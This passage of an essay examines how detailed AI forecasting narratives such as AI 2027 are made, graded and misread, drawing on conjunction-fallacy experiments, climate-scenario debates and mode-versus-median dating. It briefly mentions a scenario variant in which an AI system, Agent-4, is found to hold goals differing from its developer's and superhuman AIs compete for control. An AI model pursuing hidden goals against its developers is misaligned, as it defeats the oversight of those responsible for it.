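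Grading is a weaker argument for month-by-month narratives. Dates let two people find the month in which their expectations diverge. Participants at Lifland's workshop made use of this when they read one another's stories up to a given stage and estimated when superintelligence would arrive if events had gone that way so far. But separate questions with probabilities work better for scoring alone. Most claims in AI 2027 have no stated probability, so a reader cannot tell whether a wrong claim would surprise the authors or was a detail they would have bet against. Kokotajlo partly accepts this, and told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that stories complement ordinary forecasts and do not replace them.

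The AI 2027 team hoped other people would write rival scenarios, but few good ones have appeared. The team offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast. About fifteen people had entered the scenario contest by mid-2025, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were very poor. Lifland told Filan he was still disappointed by how little good work had built on AI 2027, even though the scenario had drawn far more attention than he expected. Critics were more useful when they found errors in the timelines model, but they were checking its equations and data rather than the story.

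Lifland acknowledges that adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to be true. Suppose a story makes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and with twenty such claims it is about 1%. AI 2027 makes hundreds of claims, and Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the chance of exactly this story coming true is "extremely small". Readers may still give it too much credence, because detail can make a story more persuasive even as it makes it less probable.

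Filan defended such narratives by suggesting that a realistic story needs some unlikely events, because the real future will contain many, and that readers should therefore judge the story on its overall shape. Lifland largely accepted this. The defence is reasonable, but authors who haven't said in advance which details belong to the overall shape can decide afterwards that the ones they got wrong were incidental. The note on neuralese shows how to prevent this, and similar notes on every major assumption would make it much easier to hold authors to account.

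### Other dated narratives

Kokotajlo used nearly the same method alone in 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026, which he estimates took two months of half-time work. AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work, at least thirty times as much labour. Much of the extra labour was checking before publication. In 2021 he corrected the text after posting it, for example when the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that many Americans over forty get their news from television, radio and print rather than social media.

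The earlier essay names real companies and has fewer numbers. Kokotajlo told Collier that his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge properly how wrong they were. AI 2027 avoids that problem by giving running figures for revenue, power and compute, although its invented company creates another. Kokotajlo had meant to continue the 2021 story until AI transformed the world but, as he wrote when AI 2027 came out, he "chickened out". He therefore never had to describe AIs more capable than people, which is the most speculative part of AI 2027.

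*A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, another solo narrative, was published under the name L Rudolf L shortly before AI 2027. It covers fifteen years in three parts. Kokotajlo cites it as a model because it follows politics, ordinary life, technology and AI safety together, while weaker stories skip years or leave important questions open. A longer span allows for slow changes in work and institutions, but readers must wait longer to check most of the predictions.

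The team has also tried changing an existing story, which takes less work. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from AI 2027 but gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only one month behind at the start of 2027, because several companies were competing closely for the lead in early 2026. It also changes what happens to Agent-4 after OpenBrain discovers that its goals differ from the company's. Readers who know the original can see what changed and don't have to judge an entirely new scenario. But because the story makes both changes at once, they can't tell which one produced a different outcome unless someone also writes versions that make each change alone.

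## Whether detail makes a story seem likelier than it is

The AI 2027 team knew that each detail they added made their story less likely to come true, but readers may not take this into account. Psychologists' experiments since the 1970s suggest that detail misleads both professional forecasters and the public about how likely a story is.

### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction is a statement that two things are both true. By the conjunction rule, it cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

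P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The rule holds even when A makes B more likely, because every future that contains both A and B also contains B.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Among students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging how closely each description resembled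 Linda. They call the error the conjunction fallacy.

They then tried to make the error harder to commit. When 142 students had only the two statements to compare, 85% still chose the conjunction. Some might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", so another group rated the statement that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. In that group, 57% still rated the feminist version higher. A hypothetical $10 bet gave a similar rate, 56%. The lowest rate was 36%, among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the statements on a scale.

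The error is also much rarer when people estimate how many cases out of a total fit each description. Some psychologists think this is partly because a count is less ambiguous than the word "probable", which has several everyday meanings. Readers of a scenario can check their judgment by imagining a hundred futures and estimating in how many the whole story happens.

The study closest to scenario work took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. No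 forecaster saw both versions, so none individually broke the rule. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that, for the same reason, forecasters could not have taken the shorter statement to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by the causal link between the two events. People find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and the higher conditional estimate raises their answer. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the age described a second, unrelated man. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people are particularly prone to error when a conjunction includes a hypothetical cause, and writers of AI narratives choose events that plausibly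 cause one another.

### Imagining a future and listing its forms

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Explaining the imagined event had no further effect in either experiment.

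Listing the ways in which an event could happen has a similar effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) accounts for this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

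Suppose "a serious AI accident by 2031" has a support of 4 and "no serious AI accident by 2031" has 6. The judged probability of an accident is then 40%. If the question instead mentions an accident in a hospital, a power grid, an army or anywhere else, those four parts might have supports of 2, 1, 2 and 3, which total 8. The judged probability then rises to 8/14, or 57%, although both descriptions cover the same events. Support theorists call this unpacking. It leaves the correct probability unchanged because it only lists alternatives, whereas a conjunction adds requirements, which can lower the correct probability but never raise it.

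The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. As they considered increasingly specific stories, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta drifting towards the United States, they raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough.

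Tetlock distinguishes hedgehogs, who rely on one favourite theory, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate ambiguity. Foxes usually forecast better, but Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, note that he led more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book on an investment website, adds that the effect was larger for experts than for non-specialists, for stories of change than of continuity, and for more detailed scenarios. The people most prone to this error are therefore open-minded specialists imagining dramatic change, which describes many writers and readers of AI scenarios.

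Tetlock also found that the experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the total of 158%, which would be wrong whatever happened to Canada. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made experts take its break-up more seriously would have worsened their forecasts. LeCompte calls the evidence of reduced accuracy limited.

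Planners can make the estimates add up to 100% by dividing each one by 1.58, which would turn 79% into 50%. But this keeps the proportions between the estimates, so if the exercise gave more attention to break-up than to continuity, break-up would still have too large a share.

### When the explanation is the problem

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularised the term "narrative fallacy" in *The Black Swan* (2007) for the habit of linking facts into a causal story and then overestimating how well one understands them. People often do this when explaining the past, without estimating any probabilities. The legend of Shell's foresight is an example. Shell wrote scenarios about an oil crisis and came through one, but that doesn't show that the scenarios gave the company an advantage over its rivals.

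The conjunction fallacy is an error about probability that doesn't require a causal story. People can rank "feminist bank teller" as likelier than "bank teller" without believing that feminism leads women into banking. Readers of a story about AI commit this fallacy if they think "a chip blockade and a stalled AI industry" is likelier than a stalled AI industry. If the industry does stall after a blockade, and they assume without checking that the blockade caused it, they commit the narrative fallacy.

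### The argument against detailed AI narratives

Critics can combine these findings into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adding a claim to a story can never make the whole story more probable, and usually makes it less so.
2. A narrative such as AI 2027 contains so many uncertain claims that it almost certainly will not happen as written.
3. Readers nevertheless find an outcome likelier when a detailed story leads up to it.
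4. Detailed narratives therefore make readers expect their outcomes more than they should.

By the conjunction rule, adding claims to a story makes the story as a whole less likely. Adding a whistleblower to AI 2027 makes it less likely to come true in full, but doesn't make superhuman AI in 2027 any less likely. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus repeats his earlier judgement that there is "some very small probability" of the future going exactly as AI 2027 describes, and he treats later changes in the forecast as vindication. But an equally detailed story in which AI stalls would also have a very small probability of coming true exactly. Marcus also claims that events might not go "anything at all like" the story. This does concern the broader outcome, but the amount of detail in the story can't support it, so it needs evidence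 about AI.

The probability of a whole story depends on how its steps are related. If a story has twenty independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But steps in an AI story often have common causes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress stays fast and a 20% chance that it slows. Each step has a 99% chance of happening if progress stays fast and a 54% chance if it slows. The overall chance of each step is still 90%, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9. But the chance that all twenty happen is now about 0.8 × 0.99²⁰, or 65%.

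Dependence can also make the whole story less likely. If the steps compete for the same chips and staff, so that exactly two of the twenty always fail, each step can still have a 90% chance while the full story has no chance of happening. If 0.9 is instead the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones happened, it already accounts for dependence, and multiplying gives the correct answer, 0.12. Anyone who quotes such a figure needs to say whether the steps' probabilities are conditional.

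The experiments support the premise that detail makes a story seem likelier to readers, but only for short descriptions. The forecasters in Istanbul read a sentence, while AI 2027 takes hours to read and includes warnings about its uncertainty. The length might increase the effect and the warnings might reduce it, but none of these experiments tested either.

The conclusion follows from the three premises only if readers' expectations were about right before they read the story. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and another how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average answers were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. These can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The first group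 may have answered too low because they forgot about earthquakes.

### Why the likeliest steps make a story too fast

A less familiar error affects the dates in a narrative. If a writer divides the path to superhuman AI into ten sequential steps and gives each step its most likely duration, the final date will usually be too early.

This happens because a step cannot take less than no time but can take far longer than expected. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, has this shape. Let each step have a median duration of 3 months and a spread, σ, of 0.8, so that about two-thirds of durations fall between 1.3 and 6.7 months. The most likely duration, or mode, is shorter than the median, and the mean is longer:

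mode = 3 × e^(−0.8²) = 1.58 months, and mean = 3 × e^(0.8²/2) = 4.13 months.

| Way of estimating the total for ten steps | Months |
|---|---|
| Add the ten modes | 16 |
| Add the ten medians | 30 |
| Add the ten means | 41 |
| Take the median of the total, if the steps are independent | About 40 |

Over ten steps, one or two very long delays are normal, so the median total is close to the sum of the means. The longest step typically takes about ten months. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing all ten within 16 months is less than one in a thousand, even though the 16-month story uses the most likely duration for every step.

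Dependence between the steps reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If a single cause, such as the supply of compute, makes all ten steps equally fast or slow, the most likely total really is 16 months, but the median is 30 months and the chance of finishing within 16 is only about 21%. The total can also be shorter than the sum of the steps if some of them overlap.

Lifland told Filan that basically everyone on the AI 2027 team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the takeoff as a whole, though what the year was meant to convey was later disputed. The date therefore did not come simply from adding up such steps, but the problem would still arise within the story wherever the writers gave several consecutive breakthroughs their most likely durations. They could avoid it by estimating the total time first and then letting one or two steps take much longer than the others, even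 without a particular reason to expect delays there.

### Three replies in defence of detail

Defenders of narratives say that a story is only one sample of how the future could go, so its low probability is no objection. A meteorologist can learn from one simulated storm without expecting the real storm to follow the same path. This defense works if authors claim only that their story is typical of the futures they expect, but a story made up of the likeliest steps has far fewer delays and surprises than a typical future. A single story also can't show how much the possible futures vary, so readers need several stories or a probability distribution to see that.

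They also argue that vague forecasts make the same assumptions without stating them. "AI will transform the economy by 2035" mentions no data centres, but it cannot come true without enough chips, electricity and customers. Leaving these out does not make them more certain. This is a good reply for assumptions that the outcome depends on, but not for details it could happen without, such as the memo leaked to the New York Times in AI 2027. To estimate how likely the outcome is, a critic should therefore multiply only the probabilities of the steps it requires, then add the probability of reaching it by other routes.

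The most persuasive reply is that people may give unfamiliar futures too little probability until someone describes them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against relying on them to judge its probability. Some experts also err by dismissing alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who were strongly committed to a theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock recommends imagining such alternatives to counter hindsight bias, which makes it hard to remember how little one knew before an event.

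Detail can therefore correct one error and cause another, and a reader who finds a story more believable cannot tell from that alone which has happened. One precaution is to write down probabilities for the outcome and its alternatives before reading, then revise them afterwards so that they still add up to 100%. A reader who raises the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 from 10% to 25% then has to take 15 percentage points from the slower futures, and should be able to name something in the story, other than its vividness, that justifies the change.

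## Plausibility, likelihood and whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Scenarios rarely come with probabilities, so readers who write down their own beforehand usually have nothing to compare them with. Most scenario planners require only that a scenario be plausible, and many refuse on principle to say how likely it is. Climate researchers have argued about that refusal since 2000, and AI 2027 set off a similar argument in 2025.

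### What "plausible" can mean

Planners who call a scenario implausible usually mean that its chance is too small to bother with. The literal meaning of "plausible", that something could happen, excludes very little, because many absurd futures break no law of nature. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the design for the next round of climate modelling, explicitly defines a plausible emissions path as one with "a non-negligible likelihood of occurring". This definition sorts probabilities into two grades, negligible and non-negligible. Whether a chance is negligible depends on the stakes, since a 1% chance of flooding matters more to a nuclear power station than to a car park.

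The kind of future a story represents, such as one where a few companies control very capable systems, has to have a non-negligible probability, but the exact story does not. Twenty tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,048,576 different sequences, and each is plausible even though its probability is below one in a million. A detailed story about AI can likewise be plausible even though its exact events are very unlikely. Writers seldom say exactly which kind of future their story represents.

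In the mid-twentieth century, the economist George Shackle proposed judging outcomes by how much each would surprise a person, as an alternative to probability. Probabilities of rival outcomes have to add up to 100%, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility must take some probability from the old ones. Surprise has no fixed total, so a planner who finds five outcomes entirely unsurprising can think of a sixth and find that unsurprising too. This suits long-range planning, where nobody can list every outcome, but it doesn't help a planner with a limited budget choose between two unsurprising futures.

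Groups often settle what counts as plausible by discussion. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014) describes how hard this was in NanoFutures, an American project on the social effects of nanotechnology. *Understanding "plausibility"*, a paper on the governance of new technologies, finds no consensus on what plausibility means or how to test for it. Whatever definition planners prefer, they make a rough judgement of probability when they exclude a future because it seems too far-fetched.

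### The case against numbers

Wack regarded uncertainty as a permanent feature of business and wanted managers to reason about it instead of asking planners for the right forecast. Van der Heijden wanted managers to treat every scenario as equally plausible so that they would think about all of them. Schwartz warned in *The Art of the Long View* that if planners attached probabilities, managers would be tempted to take only the most likely scenario seriously.

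Suppose the imaginary AI regulator gives Gatehouse 35%, Utilities 30%, Workshops 20% and Flood 15%. If its staff then prepare only for Gatehouse, in which two companies race ahead, they are preparing for a scenario they think probably won't happen.

The percentages also have no clear meaning. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s partly because probabilities assume a complete list of outcomes, only one of which can happen. The regulator's list of four stories is incomplete. In Flood, a training method leaks in 2028, and a world in which it leaked in 2029 would match none of them. The 35% must therefore refer to something broader than the Gatehouse story.

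This is a good reason not to attach percentages to stories, but it does not rule out probabilities for broader outcomes. Shell's planners used the low odds of large oil finds to discredit their "three-miracles" scenario. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, review the history of both terms and conclude that planners should stop treating them as alternatives and combine them in more ways. They call their proposals tentative.

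### The case for them

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, produced with six computer models, and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its report the following year projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers needed to know how likely the warming was, and that if the experts would not estimate this, people who knew less would.

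Two readers could easily infer different risks from the range. If one treats every value between 1.4°C and 5.8°C as equally likely, the chance of more than 5°C is 0.8 / 4.4, or 18%. Another might assume that the middle of the range is most likely and that the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end, which gives 7%. Both readings are consistent with the report, but the first reader would plan for more than twice the risk.

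Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Their paper *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) contrasted social change with the natural sciences, where repeated experiments show how often each result occurs. Because history runs only once, probabilities can't come from counting past cases, but they can still express how confident someone is, as when forecasters put the chance of an election result at 60%. However, forecasters learn from many questions that resolve within months, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts for 2100.

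Granger Morgan and David Keith, who both worked on energy policy, added a psychological argument for probabilities in 2008. They feared that detailed storylines without probabilities would make users overconfident, because a vivid account of a few futures makes other futures harder to imagine. Stephen Millett, who had built scenarios for clients of the Battelle research institute, also favoured probabilities in 2009. Managers deciding where to invest want to know which future is likelier, and they will form a view whether or not the planner helps.

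### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists soon saw how people use a scenario that has no probability. In 2007 researchers began choosing a few emissions pathways for the next generation of climate models. According to *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a commentary on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, they aimed to span 99% of the scenarios already published, so that modellers could start work while others wrote the social and economic stories. The highest pathway, RCP8.5, was therefore deliberately placed near the top of the published range.

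Many researchers and journalists described the climate scenario RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020. In passages quoted in GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*, they wrote that the scenario was meant to explore "an unlikely high-risk future" and required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They calculated that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that the pathway was still the best guide to emissions up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on uncertain land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. Even a perfect match to 2020 would be weak evidence that coal use would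 grow fivefold by 2100, as the pathway required.

Part of the dispute was over the term "business-as-usual". *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two prominent scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who in 2021 defended it as an accurate name for a future with no climate policies. The term describes an assumption in the scenario, but a city engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall could easily read it as a prediction of what will probably happen. A published probability would have corrected that misreading.

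The case supports Schneider's view that people assign weights anyway. It is weaker evidence that scenarios should carry probabilities, because planners could also have chosen a better name. The newest scenarios, published in April 2026, try this with names that describe emissions, from Very Low to High. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that none of them now assumes a world without climate policy. In the High scenario, governments instead roll back existing policies. He estimates that this leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for the previous highest scenario when he runs both through the same simple climate model.

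Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They acknowledge that other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but say that these rest on judgements that the field does not widely share. They do expect people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios in between, because High should be "as high as plausible" and Very Low as low as plausible. They also warn that Medium, which extends current policies, is not a "most likely" scenario.

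Some people still read the change as an admission of error. In May 2026 President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and has published no such statement. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, wrote that the old high scenarios "describe impossible futures". Under the new design's definition, an implausible scenario has a negligible chance of occurring, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

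A more serious dispute is whether the old scenario became implausible or always was. Van Vuuren and colleagues credit cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. Pielke denies that renewables or policy made the difference. Hausfather's estimate falls between these views. The previous highest scenario ends about 1.7°C warmer than the world's current course, and he attributes roughly 0.7°C of that gap to real progress and the rest to a baseline that was never very likely. If RCP8.5's designers had given it a 5% chance in 2011, it would now be clear that they did not expect it. They would also have had to defend that figure, so this argument would have started a decade earlier.

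Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, questions whether even the new, lower High scenario is plausible. But Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that warming in that scenario could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than scientists' best estimate.

### The most likely year

AI 2027 stated how likely its date was, but many readers misunderstood it. The dispute comes from the difference between the mode, which is the most likely value, and the median, which has half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the other 48% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029 because the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until that year. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving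 AGI only a 26% chance of arriving by the end of it.

On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after AI 2027 was published, the AI Futures Project added a note near the top of its website saying that the authors did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". By then Kokotajlo was giving later dates in public. Marcus announced that the co-creator of AI 2027 had officially postponed it, and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled.

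There is a good defence of AI 2027 against the charge that its team postponed AGI, because they had never given 2027 as a firm date. A footnote in the original gave their longer median forecasts, so readers who checked it knew that the team thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. Forecasters should also change their estimates when new evidence arrives.

The critics also have a point. The title names one year, the introduction calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal, and most people don't read footnotes. Part of the change was also real. The team's estimate of when a superhuman coder would arrive had moved by nearly five years, mostly because of repairs to its model. Even readers who understood the difference between a mode and a median had reason to feel let down if they had relied on the first version.

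But Marcus goes too far in the other direction when he writes that AGI is "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term". In the made-up distribution above, AGI has a 41% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, just before that term ends. A later median does not reduce such a chance to zero, so the change of date does not support his claim, although he has other reasons to expect slow progress.

The disputes over RCP8.5 and AI 2027 suggest that a probability prevents misreading only if readers see it. RCP8.5 had no probability, and AI 2027 gave one in a footnote. Stating the team's estimated probability of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 in a sentence under the title would probably have prevented much of the later dispute.

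### Probabilities that are not attached to a story

A planner can assign probabilities to broad ranges of outcomes and use each story to illustrate one range. The regulator would first have to close the gaps between its scenarios. Its concentrated worlds have three or fewer leading companies and its dispersed worlds have dozens, so a world with eight fits neither. If it divides the first axis at ten companies and the second by whether AI systems can work alone for a month, every possible 2031 falls into exactly one of four ranges.

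The 35% now clearly means the chance of fast progress and at most ten companies, with or without the events of the Gatehouse story. The probabilities also show how the axes are related. With 15% for the Flood region, control is dispersed in 15 / (35 + 15), or 30%, of the fast futures and in 20 / (30 + 20), or 40%, of the slow ones. Scenarios described only as plausible cannot show that difference. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, however, and a world with eleven companies may have far more in common with Gatehouse than with Flood.

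Conditional probabilities measure what is likely if a given scenario happens, without estimating how likely the scenario itself is. Hausfather ran each emissions scenario through 841 versions of a simple climate model and counted how many passed each level of warming. In the Medium scenario, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. In the High scenario, it is around 60% by 2150. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) took the same approach in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, estimating the chance of dangerous warming for different pathways.

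These figures need only knowledge of the climate, but they cannot give the overall risk. If Medium and High were the only possible futures, and High had probability h, the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 would be

0.25 × (1 − h) + 0.60 × h.

This is 28.5% if h is 10% and 42.5% if h is 50%, so anyone who needs the total has to weight the scenarios.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions about AI, such as how timelines would differ with different investment or diplomacy, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether her decision would change it. But she needs to know what a policy would cause, and a conditional probability may only reflect what tends to accompany it. For example, governments might sign an AI treaty mainly after a serious accident, in which case accidents could be more common in futures with a treaty even if the treaty prevents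 some of them.

Another method attaches a group of short-term questions to each long-term scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) call these groups question clusters in *A Better Crystal Ball*. They argue that scenarios give too broad a view of the future and that forecasts give too narrow a view. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so asking them directly about 2050 makes no sense.

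Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. For Triumphant China, they ask whether China will control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will have more weekly viewers than Voice of America among African audiences. Each question is precise enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Forecasters keep updating their answers, so if the probabilities in a cluster of questions rise together, planners get a warning before any of the events has happened. With an ordinary signpost, they have to wait until it appears.

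A question is useful only if a given answer is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose the regulator asks whether, at the end of 2027, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the best closed model of three months earlier. It judges the chance of a yes to be 60% if the world is heading for Flood and 15% if for Gatehouse. A yes would then multiply the odds of Flood against Gatehouse by 60 / 15, or four, taking them from 15:35 to 60:35 and making Flood the more likely of the two.

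Two of the questions about China fail this test. Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Neither result is much evidence about 2050, because both were likely even if China was on its way to dominating the world. Planners also cannot multiply together the effects of questions that share a cause. If a single leaked training method produces three yes answers, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

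The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version on its forecasting platform, Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* describes how the team chose measurable quantities that bear on a large question, such as tension between the United States and China, and combined forecasts of them. The team notes a gap between what forecasters can measure and what policymakers want to know. Someone still has to judge how much each quantity reveals about the scenario, and accurate short-term forecasts do not test that judgement.

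## How AI narratives have compared with what happened

Three well-known AI narratives contain dates that have now passed. They are Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI 2027, and *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. People have graded all three, and much depends on the rules each grader used.

### Turning a story into a score

Even among a story's claims that events could contradict, many are vague, and an author can usually find a reading under which a vague claim came true. It is fairer to grade each claim as a careful reader would have understood it when the story came out, and to write down in advance what evidence would change the verdict.

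Exact claims can also be hard to check. AI 2027 included a forecast for OSWorld, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. Before anyone could check the forecast, the test's developers had fixed its faults and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. One model's score rose from 28% to 36% on the new version and another's fell from 38% to 31%, so scores on one version can't be converted to the other with a simple correction.

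As with question clusters, claims that share a cause should not count separately. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reduced this double counting by sorting their numerical predictions into categories and averaging the categories. This put real progress at 58% to 66% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median was 84%, but they consider these higher figures a worse guide.

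Authors who grade their own scenarios know what they meant, but they also have reasons to be lenient. AI 2027 described coding agents in 2025 that took instructions through Slack or Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see an especially large amount of this use, but they judged the prediction correct in spirit because programmers were letting agents work more independently. An outside grader might have called the same prediction half right.

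A score also needs a baseline, because a story earns little credit for a forecast that anyone could have made by extending a trend, and there may be more than one trend to extend. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that the pace since 2024 might be closer to three to five months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its figures. Starting from four minutes in March 2024, doubling every seven months gives 39 minutes by February 2026, and doubling every three months gives 13.5 hours. METR actually measured twelve hours, so a story that predicted that figure would have been far more accurate than the slower trend but only slightly more accurate than the faster one.

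Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trend lines for AI capabilities by testing how well each predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

AI narratives can also be compared with other people's forecasts. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, a little high on one and too low on the other two. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A narrative's accuracy about 2025 is therefore weak evidence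 that it is right about 2027, since people who disagree about 2027 were similarly accurate about 2025.

### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project scores AI 2027 with a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the story depicted. A value of 1 means progress is matching the story's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

Company valuations give a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out at the start of April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, roughly two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so

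pace multiplier = 2.5 / 6 ≈ 0.42.

Lifland gave the team's own figure as 44% in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. The period is so short that a week's difference in either date would explain the gap.

The multiplier suits quantities that grow steadily, but it makes little sense for single events such as an election or a new law, which can come early or late for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI.

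### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote his first narrative in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The table compares some of its main developments with events.

| Year in the story | What the story depicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Large models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 obsolete | Broadly right, though GPT-4, which accepts images, came out in March 2023 |
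| 2023 | Intense public excitement; developers chain many calls to a model to get better results | Right |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models more than they enlarge them; the United States restricts chip exports to China | Right about refinement; the restrictions came in late 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts, and developers train models to act as agents | AI did well at Diplomacy in late 2022; agents arrived on time |
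| 2026 | AI assistants come into their own | Right for programming, less so for everyday errands |
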